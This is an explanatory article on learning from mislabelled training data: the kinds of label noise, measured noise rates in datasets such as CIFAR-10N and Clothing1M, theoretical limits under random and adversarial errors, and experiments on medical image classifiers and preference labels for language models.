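# Learning from data that may be wrong: the limits set by corrupted labels, and the standard defences against them

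## Kinds of wrong labels and where they come from

Supervised learning is a form of machine learning that trains a program, called a model, on examples with answers. Each example pairs an item (a photograph, a sentence, a row of medical measurements) with a label, and training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. The model can then predict labels for new items. This process relies on the labels being right, but in large datasets many are wrong. These errors are usually called label noise.

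Suppose a garden camera has taken 300 photographs, 100 each of cats, dogs and foxes, and a volunteer has typed one of the three words beside each. A photograph's true label is the word it should have under the task's definition, such as "fox" if the animal is a fox. Its observed label is the word the volunteer typed. The noise rate is the fraction of items whose true and observed labels differ. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, write it as $\eta = |\mathcal{N}|/N$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of mislabelled items and $N$ is the total number of items. If the volunteer got 60 photographs wrong, the noise rate is 60/300, or 20%.

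Training a model on these photographs starts with splitting them into three sets. The model learns from the training set, say 210 of them. A validation set of 45 is kept out of training and used to choose among candidate models or to decide when to stop training. The last 45 form the test set, which is used only after the model is finished, to estimate its accuracy on new photographs. Since the same volunteer labelled all 300, a random split puts about 42 wrong labels into the training set and about nine into each of the others. The errors therefore affect both what the model learns and how its accuracy is measured.

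### From random errors to sabotage

Two datasets with the same noise rate can be very unequal in difficulty, because the pattern of the errors matters too. The mildest pattern is symmetric noise, in which errors spread evenly over all the incorrect classes, regardless of the item. With $K$ classes and noise rate $\epsilon$, an item keeps its true label with probability $1-\epsilon$ and receives each of the wrong ones with probability $\epsilon/(K-1)$. A transition matrix lays this out as a table, with a row for each true class and the probability of each observed label along the row. For the garden photographs at 20% noise:

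| True label | Observed "cat" | Observed "dog" | Observed "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Pair-flip noise always turns one class into one particular other class. Suppose that the volunteer's mistakes are always "dog" for a cat, "fox" for a dog and "cat" for a fox:

| True label | Observed "cat" | Observed "dog" | Observed "fox" |
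|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fox | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

(Papers disagree about which way round to print the matrix. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), for instance, the columns stand for the true classes.)

In both tables every column adds up to 1, so on average the volunteer's list contains 100 of each word, just as a perfect list would, and counting the labels would not reveal the errors. The two kinds of noise differ in where the errors fall. Under pair-flip noise all 20 mislabelled cats are labelled "dog", so a model can learn the error as if it were a real pattern. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) adds that the wrong labels are visually plausible, at least when the experimenter pairs related classes, which makes this noise harder still. Methods that estimate a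 transition matrix commonly assume that the label "dog" is more probable for a dog than for an animal of any other class. Pair-flip noise breaks this assumption at a noise rate of 50%, however many classes there are, whereas symmetric noise satisfies it up to a rate of two thirds with three classes and 90% with ten.

In both tables, the error probabilities are the same for every photograph with the same true label. A fox in full daylight and a fox at dusk share a row, although the volunteer is far more likely to mislabel the second. When the probability of an error depends on the item, the noise is instance-dependent. It is described by $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$, the probability of the observed label $\tilde{y}$ given the item $x$ and its true label $y$, so each item has its own row. Suppose there are 50 photographs of foxes in daylight and 50 at dusk, and the volunteer mislabels 2% of the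 first group and 38% of the second. A single matrix would give every fox photograph the average error probability of 20%, which is too high for the daylight photographs and too low for the dusk ones.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested whether real annotators' errors depend only on an image's true class. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework, to relabel its 50,000 training images, with three workers per image, and published the result as CIFAR-10N. They then sorted the images of each true class into five clusters of similar pictures and estimated a separate transition row for each cluster. If errors depended on the class alone, the five rows would differ only by chance. For comparison, they generated artificial labels from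 the overall transition matrix of the human labels. The human rows differed from the artificial ones by far more than two clusterings of the artificial labels differed from each other, with a p-value of $1.8 \times 10^{-36}$. The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test's ten repetitions reused the same images with different random alterations, but it is hard to doubt that human errors depend on more than the class.

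A cruder calculation from the same data points the same way. The three sets of single labels had error rates of 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64%. Had the errors fallen independently, about 44% of the images would have received at least one wrong label. The actual figure was 40.21%, so the mistakes bunched on the same pictures. (Some bunching would appear anyway if certain classes were harder than others, so this is only a hint.)

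Even so, researchers still use a single matrix. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix* adopts it as the standard assumption and cites earlier work in which it was effective even when noise varied from item to item. The matrix is a usable average, and how much detail it loses depends on the data.

Deliberate corruption is hardest to handle when someone chooses the errors for their effect. A transition matrix assumes that errors occur at random with fixed probabilities, so it can misrepresent this kind of sabotage. Someone who wants the model to overlook foxes near the henhouse could relabel exactly those foxes as cats. If they were twelve of the dataset's 100 foxes, a later tally would show 0.12 under "cat" in the fox row. That looks like mild pair-flip noise, even though the model has learned nothing true about foxes near henhouses. The saboteur can also change tactics on learning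 how the dataset's owners check it. Researchers call deliberate corruption of training data poisoning, and it may involve altering the items as well as the labels. Malicious labels can also be random, and Wei and colleagues introduce symmetric noise, the easiest kind to cope with, as a model of labellers who assign them that way.

### How wrong labels arise

Some errors are slips. Annotators for CIFAR-10N earned a base rate of $0.03 per batch of ten images, and people working at that rate will sometimes click the wrong box.

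More often, an item is mislabelled because it is easy to mistake for something else. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, deliberately produced such ambiguity by degrading clean images step by step and letting a pool of classifiers vote on the label. As a photograph of a dog lost contrast, the fur, snout and ears disappeared, leaving a silhouette that could also be a black cat's. Speckles on a handwritten 5 closed its gaps until it resembled an 8. Human annotators make the same sort of mistake on small pictures. In CIFAR-100N, a companion set with 100 classes, workers confused snakes and worms with each other in about 20% of the images of those animals.

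Unclear instructions and awkward forms also cause errors. Workers on CIFAR-100N had to choose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. They got 40.20% of the final classes wrong, and in well over half of those cases they had already chosen the wrong group. Wei and colleagues had expected some groups to be hard to recognise without a little biology, so they had supplied example pictures and an easy way to go back. Similarly, a volunteer labelling garden photographs who has no instructions for pictures showing both a cat and a fox will choose between the labels arbitrarily.

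Many large datasets are labelled without human annotators. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, collected more than a million pictures of clothes from shopping websites, along with the sellers' text. If the text contained the keywords of just one of their 14 classes, that class became the label; otherwise they discarded the picture. The resulting dataset, Clothing1M, has two kinds of error. Sellers describe similar garments loosely, so some hoodies are labelled as windbreakers or jackets, which Xiao and colleagues call confusing noise. In other cases the text belongs to another picture or the keyword rule fails, and the label is unrelated to the garment, which they call pure random noise. Their model of the labelling process mixes the two kinds of noise in proportions that vary with the image. It estimated the chance of a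 correct label at 91% and 82% for two clear pictures of T-shirts, and at 24% and 31% for two that could pass for chiffon.

Wei and colleagues later found a similar mixture among paid workers, whose errors went mostly to one or a few similar classes, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. Scraping the web by search term makes the link between label and image even weaker. Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *CleanNet*, built Food-101N by collecting 310,000 images for 101 dishes from Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor, so each label records which dish a picture turned up under, whether or not the picture shows that dish.

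Language models now write labels too, and hired annotators may use them without saying so. A model that misreads an instruction can make the same mistake on every item of a given type, and asking it again may not help, whereas a hundred people will misread the instruction in different ways and a vote will cancel some of their errors. The model's noise is then instance-dependent and very consistent, which makes it easy to mistake for the truth. CIFAR-10N, Clothing1M and Food-101N all predate this practice, so their noise rates can't be used to estimate how noisy such labels are.

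When strangers supply the items or the labels, they can sabotage the dataset. Wei and colleagues blocked workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern. This removes people who give the same answer every time, but would miss someone who deliberately mislabels only a few chosen images.

### How often real labels are wrong

Measuring a noise rate requires true labels for at least part of the data. Pickler and colleagues used the rates below in their 2025 comparison of methods for detecting wrong labels.

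| Label set | Origin of the labels | Noise rate | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | Majority vote of three paid workers | 9.01% | CIFAR-10's official labels, for every training image |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | Same workers, keeping a wrong answer wherever one exists | 40.21% | CIFAR-10's official labels, for every training image |
| Clothing1M | Keywords in sellers' text | 38.26% | Hand-corrected labels for a small part of the set |
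| Food-101N | Web collection by name of dish | 18.51% | Right-or-wrong flags for part of the set |

The 40.21% needs care, because no annotator was that bad. Wei and colleagues built that set to be difficult, by choosing a wrong label for an image whenever any of the three workers had given one. A single worker's labels are wrong about 18% of the time, and voting cuts this to 9%. (Wei and colleagues' own figure for the vote is 9.03%, a difference of about ten images.)

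The error rates for the two web datasets are extrapolated from checked samples. Xiao and colleagues corrected 72,409 labels by hand and found that the sellers' keywords were right 61.54% of the time, so 38.46% were wrong. Pickler and colleagues arrive at 38.26% because they count only training images that have both a keyword label and a corrected one. Nobody has checked the other million images, so the estimate holds for them only to the extent that they resemble the checked ones. For Food-101N, Lee and colleagues estimated that about 80% of labels are correct and added 60,000 flags that mark a label as right or wrong. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) puts the share of wrong labels at 18.4%. Flagging a label takes less work than correcting it because the checker doesn't have to identify the dish, but without the correct labels, nobody can compute a transition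 matrix from the flags alone.

The rate of wrong labels in one class can also be far higher than the overall rate. Among the checked images of Clothing1M, Pickler and colleagues found a class with 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones.

### Contestable labels and unrepresentative records

Some of the errors in these counts are arguable. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of a man holding up a flatfish. The official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tend to answer "man", and those answers count as errors in the noise rate although the man is in the picture. The label "man" is contestable rather than wrong, because it doesn't conflict with the task's definition, which allows more than one answer. Changing it to "flatfish" only hides this ambiguity. Better remedies are to rewrite the definition, to allow several labels per item, or to keep the whole spread of votes, as Islam and colleagues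 do in their benchmark.

The official labels can also be wrong, and Pickler and colleagues list CIFAR among the standard datasets with known errors. In CIFAR-10N, all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images, but all three matched the official label on only 59.79%. On the difference, roughly 240 images, three people independently gave the same answer and the official label was a different one. Some of those are surely the workers' mistakes, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

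A dataset can also mislead a model when every label is correct. Suppose the volunteer makes no mistakes, but the camera caught the foxes only at night and the cats and dogs only by day. The noise rate is zero, and a model could score perfectly on the test set by treating darkness as the sign of a fox. Relabelling wouldn't help, because the labels are already right. The dataset needs different photographs. Reducing one of these faults can make the other worse. Xiao and colleagues threw out every picture whose text mentioned more than one class, which made the labels less ambiguous but left only the garments that sellers find easy to name.

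There are three usual defences against labels that are actually false. The first is a trusted sample, a small set of items whose labels someone has checked with special care, which can be used to measure the errors in the rest or to guide training. The second is to run statistical checks for labels that differ from other annotators' answers or from a trained model's predictions. The third is early stopping, which means ending training before the model memorises the wrong labels in its training set, or keeping a version saved before it did.

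## What cannot be learned from wrong labels

Suppose the garden volunteer now only has to type 1 if the animal is a fox and 0 if it isn't. Some photographs show a reddish animal at dusk, half hidden by a hedge, and 70% of their labels are 1. The animals may be foxes, with 30% of the labels wrong, or ginger cats, with 70% wrong. The dataset would look the same in both cases, and collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the fraction that are 1.

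A mixture of foxes and other animals also fits the labels. Let $p$ be the share of these animals that really are foxes, $a$ the probability that the volunteer types 0 for a fox, and $b$ the probability of a 1 for anything else. The share of 1s is then $p(1-a) + (1-p)b$. Setting this to the observed 0.7 gives one equation with three unknowns. It holds if 70% of the animals are foxes and the volunteer makes no mistakes, but also if half are foxes, all correctly labelled, and 40% of the others are labelled 1.

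The dataset alone doesn't show which labels are wrong. If the true labels were swapped throughout, so that every fox became a non-fox and the reverse, and each error probability were replaced with one minus itself, the observed labels would follow the same distribution as before. Every method of learning from wrong labels therefore needs something that the labels don't contain, such as an assumption about how the errors arise or a few animals that somebody has identified with certainty.

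The usual assumption, called the majority assumption, is that each item's true class is still its most frequent observed label. With three or more classes, a plurality is enough. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) makes this assumption for two classes by requiring a noise rate below one half. At exactly one half, the labels are random and carry no information about the true class. Above one half, they are informative again, but they can't distinguish the true rule from its opposite, which fits them equally well with a noise rate below one half.

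Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, state the assumption for any number of classes and call such noise "class-preserving". Symmetric noise satisfies it at any rate below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes. In their example, the assumption fails because wolves are more likely to be labelled as dogs than as wolves. This can happen even when the overall noise rate is low. If 1,000 animal photographs include 20 wolves, and 12 of those are labelled "dog" while every other label is right, the assumption fails for wolves at a noise rate of 1.2%. The failure can't be detected from the labels, because they would be the same if those 12 animals were dogs.

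### How random errors cancel out

A model can be far more accurate than its labels if the errors are random, because it learns from many labels at once.

Angluin and Laird proved this for two classes. They assumed a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and noise that flips each label independently with the same probability $\eta < 1/2$. The learning method picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest observed labels.

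Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out why this works. Let $e$ be a rule's true error, meaning the probability that it is wrong about a new item. The rule disagrees with an observed label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability $e(1-\eta)$, or if the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability $(1-e)\eta$. Together these make

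$$\text{disagreement} = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,e.$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, a rule with a higher true error also has a higher expected disagreement. The noise leaves the ranking of the rules intact and only squeezes them closer together:

| Noise rate | Disagreement of a perfect rule | Disagreement of a rule with 10% error | Data needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 1 |
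| 10% | 10% | 18% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 30% | 34% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 25 |
| 45% | 45% | 46% | 100 |

The last column follows from the size of the gap. Chance variation in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap one fifth as wide takes 25 times the data to detect. In general the factor is $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. It appears in Angluin and Laird's bound, which guarantees a true error below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

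$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\eta_b)^2} \ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

examples. Here $|H|$ is the number of rules on the list and $\eta_b$ is an upper bound on the noise rate, itself below one half. With that many examples, every rule's measured disagreement is probably within $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)/2$ of its expected value. This is half the gap between the perfect rule and a rule with error $\varepsilon$, so no rule that bad can overtake the perfect one.

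With 1,000 candidate rules and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 5%, the formula gives about 8,500 examples when the noise rate is close to zero, 23,500 at 20% and 212,000 at 40%. At the 40% rate, only 60% of the labels are right, yet with 95% probability the chosen rule is more than 95% accurate.

The multiples of 2.8 and 25 compare the formula with itself at zero noise, which understates the advantage of perfect labels. If every label were known to be right, a single mistake would be enough to discard a rule, and Angluin and Laird's noise-free calculation needs only 199 examples for the same guarantee. Much of the jump from 199 to 8,500 comes from the $\varepsilon^2$ in their formula, which later work reduced to $\varepsilon$. The noise factor is harder to remove. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that on the order of $d/(\varepsilon\Delta^2)$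 examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta = 1/2 - \eta$, and uses an earlier lower bound to show that this can't be much improved. Here $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. It replaces the length of the list, so the result also covers infinitely many rules.

Symmetric noise is less harmful when there are more classes, because the wrong labels are spread over more incorrect classes. Toner and Storkey's version of the disagreement formula replaces $1-2\eta$ with $1 - K\eta/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes at 40% noise this is 0.56, so by the same reasoning learning needs about 3.2 times as much data as with clean labels, compared with 25 times for two classes.

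The bound can be used without knowing $\eta_b$ in advance. A perfect rule disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the labels, so the lowest disagreement among the listed rules is an estimate of the noise rate. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on as upper bounds, and stops when the lowest disagreement is below the current guess by a margin that starts at 1/8 and halves each round. At 20% noise, the first guess fails because 0.20 is above 0.25 − 0.125. The second succeeds because 0.20 is below 0.375 − 0.0625, so the procedure returns 37.5%, which is a loose bound but sufficient for the theorem.

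This method can measure the noise from noisy labels alone only because it assumes that the list contains the true rule. Without that assumption, the opening argument still applies. A lowest disagreement of 26% could mean that the noise rate is 26% and the best rule is perfect, or that the noise rate is 20% and the best rule is wrong about 10% of items.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may also take an impractical amount of computing. Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-hard (so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently) even for rules as simple as "fox if all of these features are present". Some families of rules can be learned without this search. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains that one wrong label will ruin a method that strikes out a condition after a single contrary example. But a method that relies only on frequencies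 estimated from large samples can be corrected for the noise, and the chapter proves that any family of rules with an efficient method of this sort remains efficiently learnable at any noise rate below one half.

### An adversary with a share of the data

Random errors cancel because nobody chooses them to mislead the learning method. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered the worst case instead. Each time the method requests an example, an adversary supplies it with probability $\eta$ and can send any item with any label. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of honest examples and everything the method has done so far, and has unlimited computing power.

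Kearns and Li proved that if an adversary controls a fraction $\eta$ of the data, no method can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ when $\eta$ is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more. The adversary can therefore force an error of $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is about 11% when $\eta = 10\%$.

In the proof, two rival rules produce the same data. Kearns and Li drew positive and negative examples from separate sources. Diochnos gives a simpler version with one source, which the garden camera can illustrate. Suppose one ninth of the uncorrupted photographs come from the henhouse. The two rules agree about all the other photographs, but only the first classifies the animals at the henhouse as foxes.

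Suppose an adversary supplies 100 of 1,000 examples. Of the 900 honest examples, 800 come from elsewhere and 100 are correctly labelled photographs from the henhouse. The adversary makes all 100 of its examples henhouse photographs with the wrong label, so the dataset has 100 henhouse photographs labelled "fox" and 100 labelled "not a fox". If the other rule had been true, the same strategy would have produced the same counts. A method that picks the right rule 95% of the time when one rule is true must therefore pick the wrong rule 95% of the time when the other is, and the wrong rule fails on one ninth (11%) of honest cases.

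A better model or a faster computer would not help, and neither would more examples, since the proportions would stay the same. The argument applies only to methods that produce a rule that always gives the same answer for the same item. A rule that tossed a coin for each henhouse photograph would mislabel about half of them, or 5.6% of all cases, in either world.

Angluin and Laird showed that the limit is exact for a finite list of rules. The true rule disagrees with at most a fraction $\eta$ of the examples, because only the adversary's examples can contradict it. A rule with error $\varepsilon$ disagrees with at least a fraction $\varepsilon(1-\eta)$, because it gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the uncorrupted examples wrong. Enough data will separate the two rules if $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon(1-\eta)$, which is the same threshold as Kearns and Li's. For methods that only approximately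 minimise disagreements, Kearns and Li give a weaker guarantee, which requires $\eta$ to be below $\varepsilon/4$. If the adversary controls 10% of the data, this guarantees only that the error will be little more than 40%.

The adversary's power comes from controlling which items appear. If it could change labels but not photographs, and chance still decided which examples were open to tampering, only about 10% of the henhouse labels could be wrong, and the majority would still be right. Diochnos proves that learning under these conditions takes no more data than learning under random noise, so any rate below one half is tolerable again.

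Poisoning, as Diochnos defines it, is different again, because the attacker has a budget and chooses which examples to corrupt. Such an attacker can do great damage by changing only labels. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 photographs come from the henhouse and the attacker may change 100 labels. Reversing half of the henhouse labels leaves 100 henhouse photographs with each label, whichever rule is true, so the labels don't show which rule is right. A method that picks the wrong one misclassifies 20% of the photographs. Choosing the targets nearly doubles the damage, even though the attacker can no longer invent examples.

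This is a worst case in another respect too, because the theorem allows for any possible distribution of items, so its proof can use one with exactly the right share of henhouse photographs. In a particular dataset, the rival rules may differ on too few items for the adversary to do so much harm. Certified defences, which guarantee a limit on the damage from a stated number of changes, make use of such facts. Outside information, such as a few henhouse photographs checked by someone the adversary can't influence, would also show which rule is true.

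### Errors that gather on hard items

Honest mistakes can also favour the wrong rule if they are concentrated on particular items. Angluin and Laird give a two-item example, adapted here to foxes. Suppose every animal in the dataset is a fox, and 10% of the photographs were taken at dusk and 90% by day. The volunteer mislabels 60% of the dusk photographs and 48% of the daytime ones.

The true rule, "always a fox", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the overall noise rate and just under one half. A rule that predicts "fox" by day and "not a fox" at dusk disagrees with only 47.2%, because it matches most of the labels at dusk. More data makes the method more likely to choose this second rule, although it is wrong about 10% of the animals.

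This can't happen if the error probability is below one half for every item. Such errors are known as Massart noise, and their probability may vary from item to item up to some bound $\eta_b < 1/2$. A rule with true error $e$ then disagrees with the labels more often than the true rule does, by at least $(1-2\eta_b)e$, so choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements works as before. Real data will rarely meet this condition on every item, and it would be useful to know what happens when most items meet it and a few don't.

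Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise* (subtitled *Ignorance Is Bliss*), worked this out for any number of classes. They measure how much of the true class's lead survives at each item $x$. Let $p_j(x)$ be the probability that the true label is class $j$, and $\tilde{p}_j(x)$ the probability that the observed label is. The relative signal strength is

$$M(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde{p}_i(x) - \tilde{p}_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x) - p_j(x)}.$$

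The numerator is the leading class's lead over class $j$ among observed labels, and the denominator is the corresponding lead among true labels. Taking the minimum picks out the rival class that the noise has helped most. (If class $j$ leads in both, the fraction is 0/0, which counts as infinity and so drops out.)

For photographs that certainly show foxes, the denominator is 1 for the other two classes. If 2% of the daylight labels are "cat" and the rest are "fox", the strength is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If 38% of the dusk labels are "cat" and the rest are "fox", it is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. If that 38% were split equally between "cat" and "dog", the strength would be 0.62 − 0.19 = 0.43. If 60% of the dusk labels were "cat", "cat" would be the most common label and the strength would be zero. For an item with a single most probable class, the strength is positive exactly when the majority assumption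 holds at that item.

When there are two classes and every item has the same noise rate $\eta$, the relative signal strength is $1-2\eta$ for every item, which is the same as Angluin and Laird's shrinking factor.

Zhu and colleagues then consider all problems in which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of items have a strength of $\kappa$ or less. They compare a method's error with that of the best possible classifier, and call the difference the excess error. For any method that has only $n$ noisy examples, there is a problem of this kind on which its expected excess error is at least

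$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\varepsilon + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ hides a constant. More data shrinks the second term, and a weaker signal enlarges it. The first term never shrinks, because on the weak items the labels may point to the wrong class or to none.

The upper bound is for the simplest method available, which treats the observed labels as if they were true and minimises disagreements with them. Its expected excess error is at most

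$$\varepsilon + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right),$$

where $V$ is the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for several classes, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. If 4% of items are weak and there are ten classes, the permanent part is at least 3.6% for the best method and at most 4% for the one that ignores the noise. The small difference arises because the lower bound is built from problems in which the method knows where the weak items are. It could guess at random there and be right one time in ten.

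So ignoring the noise is close to the best anyone can do, but only in this worst-case sense, and only without further knowledge of the errors. With pair-flip noise at a rate of 60%, for example, the relative signal strength is zero throughout, and a model trained by ignoring the noise learns the wrong class for nearly everything. Someone who has the transition matrix can use it to work back from the noisy labels to the correct classes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the matrix is outside information.

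The permanent term disappears if the noise never changes any item's leading class. When each item has one certain true label, this happens exactly when the correct label is the most probable one in every row of every item's transition matrix. Errors can then depend on the item without doing lasting harm, even at noise rates approaching 90% with ten classes. The condition is stricter when the items themselves are ambiguous. Suppose that some blurred photographs show foxes 55% of the time and cats the rest, and that the volunteer mislabels 20% of the foxes as cats but never the reverse. The observed labels are then 44% "fox" and 56% "cat", so the leading class changes from fox to cat. Zhu and colleagues prove that noise is harmless for every possible degree of ambiguity only if, at each item, it spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes and the correct label is still the most likely.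 The error rate can vary between items.

Human errors are systematic, as the labels in CIFAR-10N showed, so some permanent loss is likely. To estimate it, Zhu and colleagues trained one simple classifier on CIFAR-10's official labels and another on the hardest CIFAR-10N set, in which 40.21% of labels are wrong. They used the classifiers' predictions to approximate the probabilities of the true and noisy labels, and estimated that no more than about 4% of images have zero signal. They call this a conjecture, and it depends on how well the two classifiers estimate probabilities and on having the official labels for comparison. Still, it suggests that the unlearnable share is much smaller than the noise rate.

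### Where deep networks fall outside the theorems

The limits apply to deep networks too, because Kearns and Li's theorem and Zhu and colleagues' lower bound cover any method that has only the corrupted data. The encouraging results don't carry over to deep networks as easily, and Diochnos leaves such networks out of scope.

Angluin and Laird's theorem technically applies to a network if one version of the network is exactly right, because a computer can store only finitely many versions. A network with 25 million adjustable values of 32 bits each has $2^{800{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the bound requires about 440 billion examples before any allowance for noise, so it guarantees nothing for real datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

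A network this large can also match every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Once the disagreements reach zero, the rule of choosing the model with the fewest no longer favours a good model over a bad one, since many models with perfect scores on the training labels will differ on new items. The upper bound of Zhu and colleagues has the same difficulty, because $V$ is very large for such a network. It also requires a family of models that includes the best predictor of the noisy labels, and a method that really does find the minimum number of disagreements. Ordinary training works with a smoother measure of error and comes with no such guarantee. (Networks often become more accurate than their labels before they memorise them, which early stopping exploits, but these theorems don't explain why.)

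Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large networks trained from start to finish on noisy labels tend to overfit. In their experiments, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell as the noise increased. They therefore used an existing network, DINOv2, which had been trained without labels, to turn each image into a list of numbers. They then trained a simple linear classifier on those numbers and the noisy labels, without correcting for the noise. On the hardest CIFAR-10N set, this classifier reached 95.71% accuracy, slightly below the 96.34% of ProMix, a specialised method. On the other five sets of human labels, the classifier beat ProMix and three other leading methods.

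These results are from 2024, and Zhu and colleagues say the approach needs more extensive testing. The results fit the theory well, though, because a linear classifier is too simple to memorise most of the wrong labels. The theory doesn't cover the first step, in which DINOv2 produces the descriptions. These happen to place similar animals close together. With poorer descriptions, the same classifier would have been just as robust to the noise but much less accurate.

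## How much accuracy wrong labels cost, and how they distort its measurement

In theory, random label errors mostly increase the amount of data a model needs, while errors concentrated on particular items do harm that more data does not remove. Experiments on deep networks show much the same pattern, although the theorems guarantee little for such networks.

The most direct way to measure the loss of accuracy is to train one model on correct labels and an identical one on corrupted labels, then test both on correctly labelled items. Some studies leave out the model trained on correct labels, so their results show how accuracy changes as the noise increases, but not how much the first errors reduce it.

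### Image classifiers

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on seven collections of medical images. They corrupted the labels of four collections themselves. The largest of the four, PathMNIST, has 89,996 training images of tissue from colorectal cancer slides, in nine classes.

They used symmetric noise and a more realistic, instance-dependent kind. For the second kind, they trained a network on correct labels and used its predictions to choose a wrong class for each image, so the errors went to classes that the image resembled. Each image also had its own probability of error, drawn from a range around the chosen noise rate. With ordinary training, which makes no allowance for noise, the network reached these accuracies:

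| Images | Noise | 20% noise | 50% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue (PathMNIST) | Symmetric | 94.4% | 93.8% | 13.4% |
| Colorectal tissue (PathMNIST) | Instance-dependent | 93.3% | 76.6% | 20.8% |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | Instance-dependent | 80.6% | 69.6% | 22.2% |
| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | Instance-dependent | 94.7% | 75.2% | 17.4% |
| Abdominal scans (OrganCMNIST) | Instance-dependent | 90.2% | 68.2% | 27.6% |

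(These are peak accuracies on the test set, which flatter the network. At 50% symmetric noise, for example, its accuracy had fallen to 52.3% by the end of training.)

Raising symmetric noise from 20% to 50% lowered accuracy by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs. The same increase in instance-dependent noise lowered it by 11 to 22 points. Much of the difference arises because instance-dependent noise can violate the majority assumption, that the correct label is the most probable one for each image. At 50% symmetric noise with nine classes, the correct label has a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 6%. When instance-dependent noise averages 50%, about half the images have an error probability above one half. If such an image resembles only one wrong class, that class is its most probable label.

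The collapse at 90% is less informative. If nine labels in ten are wrong and the errors are spread over eight classes, each wrong class has a probability of 11.25% and the correct one only 10%, so the labels point away from the truth. (Ma and colleagues say in one place that their random draw could also return the correct class. In that case about 20% of the labels would be right, and the network did worse than it had to.)

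The benchmark has no run with correct labels, so it doesn't show how much the first 20% of noise reduces accuracy. The lack of such a run also makes the results on real clinical errors hard to interpret. In DRTiD, a collection of retinal photographs, community health workers supplied the training labels and experts agreed on the correct ones. Ordinary training peaked at 61.5% accuracy. Some of the shortfall is surely because the task has five grades of disease and only 1,600 training images.

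Ma and colleagues also tested ten methods designed to cope with wrong labels. On PathMNIST with 50% instance-dependent noise, DivideMix had raised peak accuracy from 76.6% to 92.3%. On DRTiD it peaked at 53.6%, almost eight points below ordinary training. None of the other nine methods beat ordinary training's peak on DRTiD or on a second retinal collection, Kaggle DR+. Success against artificial noise, even noise designed to look realistic, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a clinic's own labels.

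### Preference labels

Developers of language models use a different kind of label to teach a model which answers people like. An annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A label is wrong if it marks the worse answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on these comparisons. The alternative is to train a separate reward model to score answers as the annotators would, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

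*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares language models trained on partly reversed labels with one trained on the original, clean labels. Another reward model judged their answers to 2,000 prompts, with a win rate of 50 meaning that the two models compared were equally good. The model trained with DPO on reversed labels had a win rate of 45.9 when 10% of the labels were reversed and 34.5 when 30% were, so at the higher rate the clean-label model won about two times in three.

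A model trained on corrupted labels can beat the clean-label model, though. The paper's own method had a win rate of 53.4 with 10% of the labels reversed and 55.1 with 30%, although it flagged less than a third of the reversed labels. Undoing the damage would only bring the win rate to 50. Either the original labels contained errors too, or the method improves training in some way that has little to do with noise. The second seems more likely, since the win rate didn't fall as the noise increased.

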